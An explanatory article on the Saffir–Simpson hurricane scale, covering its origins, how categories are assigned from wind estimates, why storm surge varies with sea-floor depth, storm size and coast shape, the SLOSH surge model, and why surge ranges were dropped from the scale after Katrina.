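# The Saffir–Simpson hurricane scale and the removal of storm surge from its categories

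## Hurricane categories and how a storm is assigned one

US forecasters use the Saffir–Simpson scale to assign each hurricane a category from 1 to 5, based only on its maximum sustained wind speed. The scale is named after Herbert Saffir, a consulting engineer in Florida, and Robert Simpson, a meteorologist who directed the National Hurricane Center in Miami from 1967 to 1974. The center, part of the National Weather Service within the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), issues the official US hurricane forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific.

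The original Saffir–Simpson scale, used until 2010, gave ranges of wind speed, central pressure and storm surge for its categories. The wind scale, used since then, keeps the same five categories but describes them by wind speed alone.

### The terms

A hurricane is a strong tropical cyclone, a rotating storm that forms over warm water and draws its energy from the ocean's heat. The National Hurricane Center's *Glossary of NHC Terms* classifies tropical cyclones by wind speed. A storm is a tropical depression up to 33 knots, a tropical storm from 34 to 63 knots, and a hurricane from 64 knots (74 mph). A knot is one nautical mile per hour, about 1.15 mph. In the North Pacific west of the International Date Line, a storm of hurricane strength is called a typhoon.

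A hurricane makes landfall when its center crosses a coastline. The center is fairly calm, and the strongest winds usually blow in the eyewall, the ring of cloud around it. So a hurricane's strongest winds can stay over the water when it makes landfall, and they can hit a town even if the center never reaches land.

The maximum sustained wind is the highest one-minute average wind in the storm, measured at 10 metres (33 feet) above unobstructed ground or water. Gusts can be 20 percent higher or more, according to a note to the scale in *The Saffir/Simpson Hurricane Scale*, Iacovelli's 1991 interview with Simpson. Most weather agencies outside the United States average over ten minutes, which gives a lower figure for the same storm.

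Central pressure is the lowest air pressure at the storm's center, measured in millibars. Ordinary sea-level pressure is a little over 1,000 millibars, and the central pressure of a violent hurricane may fall below 920. The lower the central pressure, the harder the surrounding air pushes inward and the faster the winds tend to be. Wind speed also depends on the storm's size, so two hurricanes with the same central pressure can have different winds.

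Storm surge is the amount by which a storm raises the sea above the predicted tide. Storm tide is the surge and the tide added together. Inundation is the depth of water above ground that is normally dry. If a hurricane raises the sea by 10 feet when the tide is 2 feet above the local reference level, the surge is 10 feet and the storm tide is 12 feet. Ignoring waves, a house on ground 7 feet above the reference level has 5 feet of inundation, and a house on ground at 13 feet stays dry.

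Official surge forecasts now give inundation, the depth of water above normally dry ground, because people understand it most easily, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Defining Storm Surge, Storm Tide and Inundation* (2013). The center uses mean higher high water, roughly the average of each day's higher high tide, as the level at which dry land begins to flood. The original scale gave surge, which a resident could not convert to a depth at the front door without also knowing the tide and the height of the ground.

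### Where the scale came from

In 1969 the United Nations commissioned a study of windstorm damage to low-cost housing. Saffir's work on it led him to a scale for hurricanes, according to *Q and A with Herbert Saffir* (Carter, 2001). The scale sorted winds by the damage they do to structures.

Simpson told Iacovelli that when he arrived at the hurricane center in 1967, he looked for a better way to warn people who needed to move. He thought the American Red Cross and emergency managers could make better decisions if he could express levels of risk. Saffir's summary of wind damage was nearly what he wanted, once he had added storm surge "and a few other things".

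Hurricane Camille struck the Gulf coast in August 1969, between Saffir's work on the scale and Simpson's. The Weather Bureau had usually given people in a hurricane's path only generic warnings, but before Camille came ashore Simpson warned of a surge of 15 to 20 feet. Popular Science's *What hurricane categories mean, and why we use them* (2017) links his interest in Saffir's scale to the aftermath of the storm.

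Simpson's additions made the scale a guide to flooding as much as to wind. The *National Hurricane Operations Plan* (1980), a handbook from the Federal Coordinator for Meteorological Services and Supporting Research for the agencies that run the warning service, contains the official text of the time. It describes a Category 3 hurricane as having a surge of 9 to 12 feet and putting escape routes under water three to five hours before the center arrived. Land lower than 5 feet above sea level might flood 8 miles inland or more. The Category 5 description included evacuating low ground within 5 to 10 miles of the shore.

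Sources date the scale to almost any year between 1969 and 1975, and most of these dates match a real step in its development. According to a page from NOAA's hurricane research laboratory, Saffir and Simpson formulated it in 1969, the year of the housing study. The editor's note to Iacovelli's interview dates the first proposal to 1971. *The Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale*, Schott, Landsea and colleagues' official description of the 2010 redesign, traces the earliest published versions with surge ranges to the 1972 edition of the operations plan. Saffir published an article in *The Military Engineer* in 1973, and Simpson published one in *Weatherwise* in 1974.

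The National Weather Service's *New Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale Is Implemented for the 2010 Hurricane Season* (2010) dates the original scale to 1975. That fits Simpson's recollection that relief agencies had used the scale for a couple of years before he left the center in 1974, and that his successor, Neil Frank, came under pressure a year later to give it to the public. So Saffir and Simpson devised the scale around 1969 to 1971, the government first printed it in 1972, the articles followed in 1973 and 1974, and the public got it in about 1975. It remains unclear why Simpson placed his first talk with Saffir in 1968, a year before Carter's date for the United Nations study, though he was speaking more than twenty years later.

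Simpson thought it was a little premature to release the scale to the public without first improving it somewhat and teaching people what the numbers meant.

### The five categories

The table combines the original and current versions of the scale. The current wind ranges come from the National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale*. The pressure and surge ranges come from the original scale and have had no official standing since 2010, though the National Park Service's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Scale* still lists them.

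| Category | Maximum sustained wind today (mph) | Maximum sustained wind today (knots) | Central pressure, original scale (millibars) | Storm surge, original scale (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74–95 | 64–82 | above 979 | 4–5 |
| 2 | 96–110 | 83–95 | 965–979 | 6–8 |
| 3 | 111–129 | 96–112 | 945–964 | 9–12 |
| 4 | 130–156 | 113–136 | 920–944 | 13–18 |
| 5 | 157 or more | 137 or more | below 920 | above 18 |

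Forecasters call a hurricane of Category 3 or higher a major hurricane. Each category has a short description of wind damage, from damaged roof shingles and gutters in Category 1 to the destruction of a high percentage of framed houses in Category 5.

Under the original scale, a storm's wind and surge could easily match different categories, in which case the wind determined its category. An appendix on the *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Scale*, from the years when the categories still included surge, gives sustained surface wind as the parameter that determines the category "in practice", because surge depends so strongly on the slope of the continental shelf. A storm therefore never had to match the surge column, which only listed the surge to expect with a given wind. The Weather Service removed the column because it was wrong on many coasts.

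During the 1970s and 1980s, forecasters used the scale's pressure column to estimate wind speed from central pressure, since the two usually change together. They relied on pressure because, according to Schott and colleagues, accurate wind measurements from reconnaissance aircraft were not routinely available until 1990.

Pressure was the better measurement in this period, and a forecaster who had it could estimate a likely wind from it. The Federal Coordinator for Meteorological Services and Supporting Research's 1980 list of what crews should measure in a storm put the position of the center first, central pressure second and wind fourth. The required accuracy was 2 millibars for sea-level pressure, and 4 knots or 5 percent, whichever was greater, for wind. In the middle of Category 3, 2 millibars is a tenth of the category's pressure range, while 5 percent of the wind speed is more than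 a quarter of its wind range. When a crew measured the wind at flight level, the forecaster also had to work out the surface wind.

Pressure's place in the scale is less clear than the table suggests. A NOAA table credited to Simpson's 1974 article includes it, but the official text of 1980 has only wind and surge. In February 2010 the National Weather Service announced that the new scale would omit pressure, yet in May Claims Journal (2010), an insurance trade publication, reported that an earlier update had removed it. Whatever the date, the removal mattered little because forecasters could by then measure the wind itself.

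### From aircraft to category

Today, if aircraft can reach the storm, the procedure begins with crews from the Air Force Reserve and NOAA flying through it. They release dropsondes, tubes of instruments that fall to the sea under a small parachute and radio back wind, pressure, temperature and humidity readings on the way down. The aircraft also carry a microwave sensor used to estimate the surface wind from the foam the wind raises on the sea.

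On the evening of October 7, 2026, forecasters upgraded Isaias, then in the southern Gulf, from a tropical storm to a hurricane. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Public Advisory Update* (2026), one dropsonde indicated maximum sustained winds of 75 mph, and another, released in the eye, measured a central pressure of 982 millibars. The wind speed put Isaias just inside Category 1, and its pressure would also have placed it there under the scale's old pressure ranges.

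Many storms spend days beyond the range of aircraft, and during that time forecasters rely on satellites. The standard method, the Dvorak technique, estimates wind speed from the pattern and temperature of the clouds. Near land, Doppler radar and weather stations also help.

None of these methods samples the whole storm at once. A dropsonde follows a single path down, and the strongest minute of wind may occur a few miles away or a few minutes later. The maximum sustained wind in an advisory is therefore a forecaster's estimate of a peak that probably no instrument recorded. The forecaster gives it in multiples of 5 knots. For the public advisory, the center converts this figure into miles and kilometres per hour and rounds each to the nearest 5. The storm's category is the row of the table that contains the result.

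Forecasters assign wind speeds in 5-knot steps, which leaves only fifteen possible values from Category 1 through Category 4. Category 1 has four (65, 70, 75 and 80 knots), Categories 2 and 3 have three each, and Category 4 has five. The usual error of the estimate is around 10 knots, or two steps, for a hurricane that aircraft have sampled. An error of that size can put any Category 2 or Category 3 storm in a neighbouring category, even one in the middle of its range.

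When Hurricane Michael struck the Florida Panhandle on October 10, 2018, forecasters estimated its wind at 135 knots (155 mph), the top of Category 4. After every storm, the National Hurricane Center reviews the evidence, including data that arrived too late for the forecasts, and produces a final record called the best track. For Michael, the center raised the wind estimate by one 5-knot step to 140 knots (160 mph), which made the storm a Category 5. It was the fourth hurricane on record to hit the United States at that strength, and the first since Andrew in 1992, according to NOAA's *Hurricane Michael upgraded to a Category 5 at time of U.S. landfall*.

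Central pressure helped settle Michael's category, much as it would have under the original scale. The pressure at landfall was 919 millibars. Weather Underground reported that three techniques for converting pressure into wind speed gave between 139 and 142 knots, and that satellite estimates generally agreed on a figure close to 140. The National Hurricane Center still described the result as uncertain. Under the original scale's pressure ranges, Michael would have counted as a Category 5 from the start, by one millibar.

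NOAA said that upgrading Michael, which came ashore at Mexico Beach, had little practical significance for the storm's effects. The five-knot revision was "well within the normal range of uncertainty", and the strongest winds had probably affected only a very small area at and near the coast.

A 5-knot revision changes a storm's category only if it crosses the boundary between two categories. Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025 with estimated winds of 185 mph. Four months later, the center's review raised the figure to 190 mph, tying the Atlantic record, according to WeatherNation's *Anniversary* (2026). Melissa remained a Category 5 because that category has no upper limit.

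### The rounding fix of 2012

Since the redesign, the wind ranges have changed only once, in 2012, because of rounding in unit conversions. Category 4 had run from 131 to 155 mph, or 114 to 135 knots. A storm of 115 knots was therefore a Category 4 in knots, but 115 knots is 132.3 mph, which rounds to 130 mph when rounded to the nearest 5, and that was a Category 3. To keep the two units in agreement, forecasters had to publish 135 mph, which they knew was the wrong conversion. Metric units caused a similar problem at the top of the range, where 135 knots rounded to 250 km/h, the speed at which Category 5 began.

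The National Weather Service fixed this problem by widening Category 4 by 1 mph at each end, to 130–156 mph (*Minor Modification of Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale Thresholds Effective May 15, 2012*, 2012). Category 3 now ends at 129 mph instead of 130, and Category 5 starts at 157 mph instead of 156. Categories 1 and 2 stayed the same. The change does not affect any storm's category, because no value in the 5-knot series falls in the ranges that changed category. A wind speed of 110 knots is still Category 3, 115 and 135 knots are still Category 4, and 140 knots is still Category 5.

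### One number for a whole storm

The category describes the strongest wind anywhere in the storm at a given moment. Most people in a hurricane's path never feel that wind. Hurricane Wilma came ashore in southwest Florida in 2005 as a Category 3 and crossed the peninsula in only four hours. Even so, most communities in Miami-Dade, Broward and Palm Beach counties, on the far side, had Category 1 or 2 conditions. Schott and colleagues, who cite Wilma as an example, write that peak winds are thought to drop by about one category within perhaps a kilometre of the coast because of friction with land and buildings. In 2004 Hurricane Charley brought Category 4 winds to the waterfront of Punta Gorda, Florida, and Category 3 conditions to the rest of the city. Hills can strengthen the wind, so parts of Puerto Rico and the Appalachians may get stronger sustained winds than flat ground would.

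A hurricane's category also changes as its winds strengthen or weaken. Michael was a Category 2 when its hurricane-force winds reached the western tip of Cuba, and it strengthened on the way to Florida. A hurricane that people remember as a Category 5 may have been that strong only when it was far out at sea.

Simpson knew that damage on the ground was even patchier. He told Iacovelli that in surveys after hurricanes, one block of houses may be almost totally destroyed and the blocks two streets away hardly touched, because the extreme winds come in streaks under clouds only a couple of kilometres across. He intended the category to describe the worst damage a storm of a given strength could do, and regarded how much of it any one household would suffer as a matter of probability. Residents cannot know beforehand where the streaks will fall, so he advised them to assume the worst and act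 on it.

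## Why equal winds can bring very different storm surges

A hurricane's wind sets its category and also causes most of its storm surge, so the original scale could list a surge next to each range of wind speeds. But the same wind may raise the water by one foot or by ten, depending on the depth of the sea near the coast, the shape of the shoreline, and the size and movement of the storm.

### Wind, air pressure and the sea floor

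Air pressure is usually the smaller cause. Under the low pressure at a hurricane's center, the sea rises until the weight of the extra water makes up for the missing weight of air. The height of this bulge is the drop in pressure divided by the product of seawater's density and gravitational acceleration, or about 1 cm per millibar. *General theory of storm surge* (Fitzpatrick and Lau, 2016) gives this as 4 inches per 10 millibars. A central pressure of 940 millibars, about 70 below normal, therefore raises the sea by about 0.7 metres (2.3 feet) at the center and by less farther out.

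A hurricane's wind pushes surface water toward land. Where the sea is deep, most of that water can flow back underneath. A shallow shelf leaves little room for this return flow, and friction with the bottom slows it, so water piles up against the coast. The sea surface then slopes upward toward the land, and the slope steepens until gravity pulls the water back as hard as the wind pushes it forward.

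Resio and Westerink (2008), in *Modeling the physics of storm surges*, use this balance as a first approximation of the surge:

rise = stress × distance ÷ (water density × gravity × depth)

The distance is the width of shallow sea under the wind. The stress is the force of the wind on each square metre of water:

stress = air density × drag coefficient × wind speed squared

The drag coefficient measures how strongly wind of a given speed drags on the water surface. Resio and Westerink put it at no more than about 0.0025 where hurricanes generate the most surge.

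A wind of 50 metres per second blowing straight onshore exerts a stress of 6 newtons per square metre on the water, assuming an air density of 1.2 kg per cubic metre and a drag coefficient of 0.002. On a shelf 100 km wide and 20 metres deep, that stress raises the water by 6 × 100,000 ÷ (1,025 × 9.81 × 20), or about 3 metres (10 feet). On a shelf 30 km wide and 50 metres deep, the same wind raises it by about 0.4 metres (just over a foot), roughly one-eighth as much.

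People on both coasts would have heard the same category. Surge models use winds averaged over 10 to 30 minutes, which are typically about 80 percent of the highest one-minute wind, according to Resio and Westerink. A wind of 50 metres per second in the formula therefore corresponds to a highest one-minute wind of about 140 mph, which is Category 4. The original scale listed 13 to 18 feet of surge for that category.

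Because the stress formula squares the wind speed, it also magnifies errors in it. If a forecaster underestimates a 100-knot wind by 10 knots, which is about the usual error, the calculated stress and surge are both 19 percent too low.

The approximation assumes a steady wind over water of constant depth, but the sea floor slopes and a hurricane's wind changes direction as the storm passes. It also ignores the depth that the surge itself adds. Including that depth lowers the example's estimate from 3 metres to about 2.8, and the correction is larger on shallower shelves.

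Waves are a more serious omission. Waves breaking near the shore push water toward the land and raise the average water level there. Resio and Westerink report that the waves' share of the surge depends heavily on the slope of the sea floor, and that on steep slopes waves contribute more than the wind does directly. So the formula probably underestimates the surge most on coasts with deep water close to shore, like the second one in the example.

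The formula also omits currents that run along the coast. In the northern hemisphere, the Earth's rotation turns moving water to the right, so when the wind drives a current with the coast on its right, water builds up against the land, sometimes long before the storm's center arrives. Surge researchers call this early rise a forerunner. Fitzpatrick and Lau generally rank the process second in importance to the direct push of the wind, and find that it raises more water when a storm is large or slow.

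### Storm size

A wide hurricane pushes on more water than a compact one with the same peak wind. In *The Influence of Storm Size on Hurricane Surge*, Irish, Resio and Ratcliff (2008) measured this effect by simulating storms that differed only in size. They wanted to know why Katrina had raised more water as a Category 3 in 2005 than the smaller Camille had as a Category 5 in 1969.

They built a simplified Gulf of Mexico in ADCIRC, a computer model of coastal water levels, with a straight northern coast and a sea floor that sloped evenly down from the shore. They sent 18 model hurricanes due north into this coast at about 11 mph. The storms had different combinations of central pressure, from 40 to 130 millibars below their surroundings, and distance from the center to the strongest winds, from 18.5 to 55.6 km. They ran each storm over eight sea floors, with slopes from 1 metre in 250 to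 1 metre in 10,000. The gentlest slope resembled the sea floor near New Orleans.

Among storms with a pressure drop of 100 millibars, the peak surge on a slope of 1 in 1,000 ranged from 2.8 metres for the smallest storm to 3.3 metres for the largest. On the gentlest slope, it ranged from 4.5 to 6.2 metres. That difference is 38 percent of the smaller figure and 27 percent of the larger, while the paper's summary says that surge varies by as much as 30 percent with size. Slope made a bigger difference than size in these runs, and the largest storm's surge nearly doubled between the two slopes.

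The formula above helps explain why a storm's size matters most where the sea floor slopes gently. A larger storm pushes water over a longer distance, but the extra distance adds much to the surge only where the water is shallow. If the sea floor drops steeply, most of that extra distance is over deep water.

Past hurricanes fit this pattern, though they are a less controlled test. Frederic (1979), Ivan (2004) and Dennis (2005) all hit the northern Gulf coast as Category 3 storms, with central pressures within 5 millibars of one another. Dennis, the smallest storm in the historical set that Irish and colleagues compiled, had its strongest winds 11 km from the center and raised the sea by 1.7 to 2.5 metres. Ivan and Frederic, whose strongest winds were 56 and 46 km from the center, raised it by 3.0 to 3.8 metres. Dennis also crossed a somewhat steeper sea floor, so size may not explain the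 whole difference.

The simulations omitted waves and tides. For hurricanes of moderate strength and size, the formula that Irish and colleagues fitted to the simulation results mostly gives surges 10 to 20 percent lower than those observed. Waves contribute roughly that share of the surge on Gulf coasts.

*The Proudman Resonance Modified* (Li, 2023) reports that studies in the 1950s found that central pressure explained about half the variation in peak surge, but found no clear correlation between surge and storm size, measured by the radius of the strongest winds. Irish and colleagues attribute the missing correlation to the data then available, which were scattered high-water marks, mostly from moderate storms on moderate slopes, where size matters least. When Simpson added surge to Saffir's wind categories, the research of the day gave him some reason to think that a storm's strength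 was a fair guide to its surge.

### Forward speed and angle of approach

A hurricane's forward speed affects surge in two opposite ways. Slow movement gives the wind more time to pile up water, while fast movement strengthens the wind on the side where the storm's motion adds to its rotation.

Irish and colleagues simulated storms moving at about 6 to 23 mph and found that faster storms produced higher surges on moderately steep sea floors. On a slope of 1 in 2,500, a storm moving 50 percent faster produced a peak surge 15 to 20 percent higher. On gentler slopes, extra speed made little or no difference.

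Other simulations, several of which Li summarises, have given different answers. In 2004 Peng and colleagues simulated 10 hypothetical hurricanes and found that slower ones produced higher surges and wider flooding. In 2009 Rego and Li ran 21 simulations of Hurricane Rita, which struck the Gulf coast in 2005, varying the storm's characteristics. Changing only the forward speed altered the volume of floodwater by about as much as moving the storm up or down one category. In 2019 Zhang and Li ran more than 1,200 simulations on an idealized coast and found that speed and angle of approach both significantly affected the peak surge.

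Some of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured and what they held constant. The peak height at the shore and the volume of water on land may not rise together, because a slow storm has longer to push water inland. Irish and colleagues also let the wind strengthen as the storm sped up. A category already includes that extra wind, so for two storms of the same category, a difference in speed mainly changes how long each has to move water.

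A storm's forward speed can also amplify the bulge of water under its low pressure. A long wave in shallow water travels at the square root of gravity times depth, which is about 14 metres per second (31 mph) in water 20 metres deep. The bulge grows as the storm's speed approaches that of the wave. A formula that Proudman published in 1929 divides the rise under a stationary storm by 1 − speed² ÷ (gravity × depth), where speed is the storm's own. Over 20 metres of water, the bulge would be 15 percent higher for a storm moving at 5 metres per second than for a stationary one, and twice as high at 10 metres per second.

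When a storm moves at exactly the wave speed, Proudman's formula gives an infinite rise in sea level. Li solved a fuller version of the equations and found a finite rise. Li's model leaves out the coast and the wind, so it isolates this one mechanism and cannot predict the surge at a real shoreline.

The angle of approach had a smaller effect in the simulations by Irish and colleagues, which varied the track from 60 degrees west to 45 degrees east of due north. Storms heading more to the west produced lower surges than those that hit the coast head-on. On the gentlest slope, storms heading more to the east matched the head-on surge or exceeded it by up to 8 percent. The largest reduction for any track was about 25 percent. The angle may matter more on a real coast, because it also determines which bays the wind blows into.

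### The shape of the coast and the tide

A bay, a bend in the coast or a line of levees can trap water, some of which would escape sideways along a straight shoreline. Before Hurricane Ike came ashore at Galveston, Texas, in September 2008, it raised the sea along much of the Gulf coast. The surge was between 3 and 4 feet at Dauphin Island, Alabama, and Grand Isle, Louisiana. Between them, where the coast curves inward east of the Mississippi River, it reached 5.8 feet at a yacht club in Mississippi and 7.5 feet at Shell Beach, Louisiana. Berg (2009), in *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Ike*, attributes the higher readings to the concave coastline.

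Marshes and other rough ground can slow the water, but how much they help depends on how long the wind blows. A common rule of thumb is that a surge loses 1 metre of height for every 14.5 km of marsh it crosses. Resio and Westerink tested this rule with a simulation of Rita. In western Louisiana, where the storm passed quickly, the surge fell by 1 metre every 11 to 19 km. In eastern Louisiana, nearly steady winds blew toward the Mississippi River levees for a full day, and the water rose by 1 metre for every 46 km of marsh it crossed until the levees stopped it.

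The height the water reaches also depends on the tide. A hurricane's surge typically lasts several hours, so a storm that arrives six hours early or late may meet a very different tide. Its category would be the same in either case, because the wind is the same.

### Ike and Charley

Schott and colleagues chose Ike and Charley to illustrate how far a surge could fall outside the range for its category.

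| | Ike in Texas, 2008 | Charley in Florida, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum sustained wind at landfall | 110 mph (95 knots) | 150 mph (130 knots) |
| Category at landfall | 2 | 4 |
| Central pressure at landfall | 950 millibars | 941 millibars |
| Farthest reach of hurricane-force winds from the center | 125 miles | 25 miles |
| Peak surge | about 20 feet | about 7 feet |
| Surge range for the category on the original scale | 6–8 feet | 13–18 feet |

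Ike's surge was high enough for a Category 5 on the original scale, and Charley's was in the range for a Category 2. Anyone who compared the two storms by the surge listed for their wind categories would have expected the greater flood from Charley.

The surge figures are less exact than they look in the table. Several tide gauges failed where Ike's surge was highest. Teams that inspected the ground afterwards estimated the surge at 15 to 20 feet, and the highest surveyed water mark was 17.5 feet, according to Berg. Charley's figure is based on visual estimates of 6 to 7 feet on Sanibel and Estero Islands, but a gauge in nearby Estero Bay measured 4.2 feet, according to *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Charley*. Even with the lowest estimate for Ike and the highest for Charley, Ike, the weaker hurricane, produced more than twice the surge.

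Wind stress grows with the square of wind speed, so Charley's strongest winds exerted nearly twice the stress of Ike's. But Charley's extreme winds reached only about 6 nautical miles from its center, and the sea had little time to respond to Category 4 winds. *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Charley* lists the storm as a Category 3 with 110-knot winds less than six hours before landfall, and it was moving at about 18 knots. The National Weather Service (2006) had expected a higher surge. It attributed the difference to the storm's increase in speed, its shrinking eyewall and a falling tide, though the tide affects the storm tide and not the surge itself.

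As Ike crossed the Gulf, its central pressure fell to 944 millibars, which Berg says would normally go with winds of about 115 knots. Ike's winds were closer to 85 knots because the pressure difference was spread over an unusually wide storm. Ike had been pushing water for days, and the water on the Texas and southwest Louisiana coasts began to rise rapidly about 24 hours before landfall. It cut off evacuation routes from the Bolivar Peninsula, across the bay entrance from Galveston, well before strong winds reached the coast. Eventually, water at least 10 feet deep covered most of the peninsula.

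Size alone does not explain the difference between the two storms' surges. Ike's eye was 40 nautical miles across, which puts its strongest winds roughly 20 km farther from the center than Charley's. In simulations by Irish and colleagues of a storm with a pressure drop of 70 millibars, moving the strongest winds that much farther out added about 0.8 metres (2.6 feet) of surge on the gentlest slope. Ike's surge was about 13 feet higher than Charley's. Ike's broad outer winds, the extra time they had to act, and the different coasts must account for much of the rest.

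Charley's surges in Cuba and Florida show how much the coast matters. The hurricane crossed western Cuba about fifteen hours before it reached Florida, with winds of about 105 knots, a Category 3. High-water marks at Playa Cajío, on Cuba's south coast, indicated a surge of 13.1 feet, which was above the original scale's range for that category. Charley was stronger when it reached Florida, but its surge there was far below the range for its category.

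### How SLOSH calculates a surge

The National Weather Service calculates surge with SLOSH (Sea, Lake, and Overland Surges from Hurricanes), a computer model that takes most of these factors into account. A forecaster enters the storm's track, forward speed, central pressure and the distance from its center to its strongest winds. Maximum sustained wind is not an input, according to NOAA's technical report *SLOSH* (1992). The model calculates the storm's winds from its pressure drop and size. In practice, forecasters have derived the starting pressure drop from the wind speed in the official advisory, so the wind speed that determines the storm's category still affects the surge calculation indirectly.

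SLOSH next converts the wind into stress on the water. Its developers chose one drag coefficient by comparing calculated and observed surges for 43 past storms, and they use it for every hurricane and coast. They don't adjust it to match each storm because a value that fits one hurricane perfectly may fail for another.

The SLOSH model divides the sea and the low-lying land into a grid. The cells are small near the bay or city being studied and larger farther away, so one grid can cover both a harbor and a wide stretch of open sea. At each short time step, the model calculates how wind, air pressure, the slope of the water surface, friction and Earth's rotation move water between cells, then updates the water level in each one. Land cells start dry and fill when rising water reaches them. Levees, dunes and raised roads hold the water back until it overtops them.

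The result is the height of still water, without the crests of individual waves. The 1992 version also omitted rain and normal river flow, and added the tide only after calculating the surge; newer versions can include the tide at every step. The equations have no separate term for waves, and the developers relied on the calibration to capture the average effect of waves. Resio and Westerink object to this approach in older surge models because the contribution of waves varies too much between coasts for a single correction.

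SLOSH's simple wind calculation is fairly accurate. Houston and colleagues (1999) compared it with detailed analyses of measured winds for seven cases from five hurricanes. The peak wind speeds differed by 6 percent or less in six cases, but SLOSH's was 15 percent too low in the seventh, Hurricane Emily of 1993. Moderate errors in the friction that the model applies to the wind also have a limited effect on the calculated surge. Too much friction weakens the calculated wind but turns it more sharply toward the storm's center, and the effects of these two changes on the surge partly cancel out.

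NOAA says the calculated surge is accurate to within about 20 percent when the hurricane is adequately described. For a calculated surge of 10.5 feet, that is a range of 8.4 to 12.6 feet. This is wider than the 9 to 12 feet that the original scale gave for Category 3, even though the model uses the storm's pressure, size, speed and track along with a map of the coast.

A hurricane may also take a different track from the one forecast, so forecasters now run SLOSH many times with slightly different storms. Irish and colleagues point out that, for decades, people who used surge models tended to attribute the results to intensity and present them by Saffir–Simpson category, even though the calculations had included the storm's size.

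## Katrina and the 2010 decision to remove surge from the scale

In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina raised the sea by nearly 28 feet at Pass Christian, Mississippi. Its winds at landfall made it a Category 3, for which the original scale listed a surge of 9 to 12 feet. The National Weather Service did not withdraw the surge ranges until February 2010.

### From Category 5 to Category 3 in a day

Katrina crossed southern Florida on August 25 as a Category 1 and then strengthened over the Gulf of Mexico. On August 27 it nearly doubled in size. Early on August 28 it went from a weak Category 3 to a Category 5 in less than 12 hours. It peaked that afternoon with winds of 150 knots (175 mph) and a central pressure of 902 millibars, according to *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Katrina* (Knabb, Rhome and Brown, 2023).

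That night the eyewall broke down before a new one had fully formed, and the peak wind dropped quickly. Katrina came ashore near Buras, Louisiana, at 6:10 on Monday morning with winds of 110 knots (125 mph). It made landfall again at the Mississippi border about three and a half hours later, with winds of 105 knots (120 mph). The storm had hardly shrunk, though, and hurricane-force winds still reached at least 75 nautical miles east of the center.

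On the original scale, Katrina's 110-knot winds at Buras were Category 3, its pressure of 920 millibars was Category 4, and the surge it was about to bring to Mississippi was Category 5. No previous Atlantic hurricane on record had winds that low at such a low pressure.

Forecasters first rated Katrina a Category 4 at its Louisiana landfall and lowered it to Category 3 only after later analysis. Aircraft east of the eye had measured winds of 130 to 135 knots at flight level. Forecasters normally estimate the surface wind as 90 percent of the flight-level wind, which gave about 120 knots. When they later compared the flight-level winds with dropsondes and other surface measurements, they found that the right fraction that morning was about 80 percent or even less, which put the surface wind at 108 knots at most. They settled on 110 knots because the instruments had probably missed the strongest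 wind.

As Katrina came ashore, the public heard a category higher than 3. *Oversight Hearing on NOAA Hurricane Forecasting* (Mayfield, 2005), the hurricane center director's written testimony to Congress, includes a timeline that lists Katrina as a Category 5 from early Sunday and a Category 4 from 2 a.m. on Monday through the Louisiana landfall. Nobody there can have stayed home because they heard that a Category 3 was coming ashore on Monday. Katrina had been a Category 3 for most of Saturday, when many people were deciding whether to leave, but by then the forecasts were for a Category 4 at landfall and possibly a Category 5.

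### The surge, and what the advisories said about it

Surveys after the storm found a surge of 24 to 28 feet along about 20 miles of the Mississippi coast, centered on St. Louis Bay. The surge was 17 to 22 feet from Gulfport east to Pascagoula, and 10 to 15 feet around Dauphin Island, Alabama. The water reached at least 6 miles inland in many parts of coastal Mississippi, and as far as 12 miles along bays and rivers. Many tide gauges failed, and the sea had destroyed so many buildings along the shore that few were left to check for water marks.

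Knabb and colleagues attribute the height of the surge mainly to Katrina's size. Waves added to it, including swell that the storm had generated a day earlier as a Category 4 and 5. This swell was still arriving after Katrina's wind, and therefore its category, had fallen. At a buoy 64 nautical miles south of Dauphin Island, the average height of the highest third of the waves was 30 feet on Sunday evening and 55 feet on Monday morning, which equaled the highest that the government's buoys had ever measured.

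The National Hurricane Center forecast Katrina's surge by running SLOSH, its surge model, for the actual storm rather than by using the scale. In its public advisory at 10 p.m. on Saturday, 32 hours before the Louisiana landfall, it forecast a surge of 15 to 20 feet, and up to 25 in places, while Katrina was still a Category 3. On Sunday morning the center raised the forecast to 18 to 22 feet, and up to 28 in places, and that afternoon it added that water could overtop some levees in the New Orleans area. At 8 a.m. on Monday, when it estimated the wind at 135 mph, it was still forecasting 18 to 22 feet. The original scale listed a surge of 13 to 18 feet for that wind speed.

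Knabb and colleagues call the surge forecasts quite accurate. The highest forecast was almost exactly right. The main forecast range matched the surge along the eastern half of the Mississippi coast but was a few feet too low for the 20 miles that had the worst flooding.

On Sunday, when Katrina was a Category 5, the surge column correctly put its surge at "above 18 feet". The column became wrong only when the wind weakened, and by then most people who were going to leave had left. The National Weather Service's *Service Assessment Hurricane Katrina* (2006) cites local media estimates that about 80 percent of the population of New Orleans evacuated. A University of New Orleans study published that July, before the storm, had expected about 60 percent to evacuate in southeast Louisiana for a Category 4 or 5. The 80 percent figure is rough, and Knabb and colleagues write that it is unclear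 how many of the 1.2 million people under some form of evacuation order left. Still, Katrina is much better evidence that surge and wind can diverge than that the surge column misled anyone.

### The comparison with Camille

Many people on the Mississippi coast judged Katrina by Camille, which had struck there in 1969 as a Category 5. Residents had assumed for generations that no storm could be worse, according to Claims Journal's *Gulf Coast Can’t Forget Hurricane Camille of 40 Years Ago* (2009). "The bad thing was we gauged everything by Camille," Bobby Eleuterius, a longtime supervisor of Harrison County, said in InsuranceNewsNet's *Camille vs. Katrina*. A City of Biloxi document also calls Camille the benchmark disaster until Katrina.

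At Pass Christian, the surge reached 24.6 feet in Camille and 27.8 in Katrina. The Camille figure comes from debris lines and from water marks inside the three buildings left standing, according to Hurricane Science, an educational website. The storms differed more in how much of the coast they flooded. Camille was compact, with an eye 11 miles across to Katrina's 37, and its highest surge covered a much narrower stretch of shore. A homeowner some distance from Pass Christian who had stayed dry in 1969 could learn little from Camille about where the water from a storm twice as wide would stop. Katrina destroyed homes and businesses that had survived Camille.

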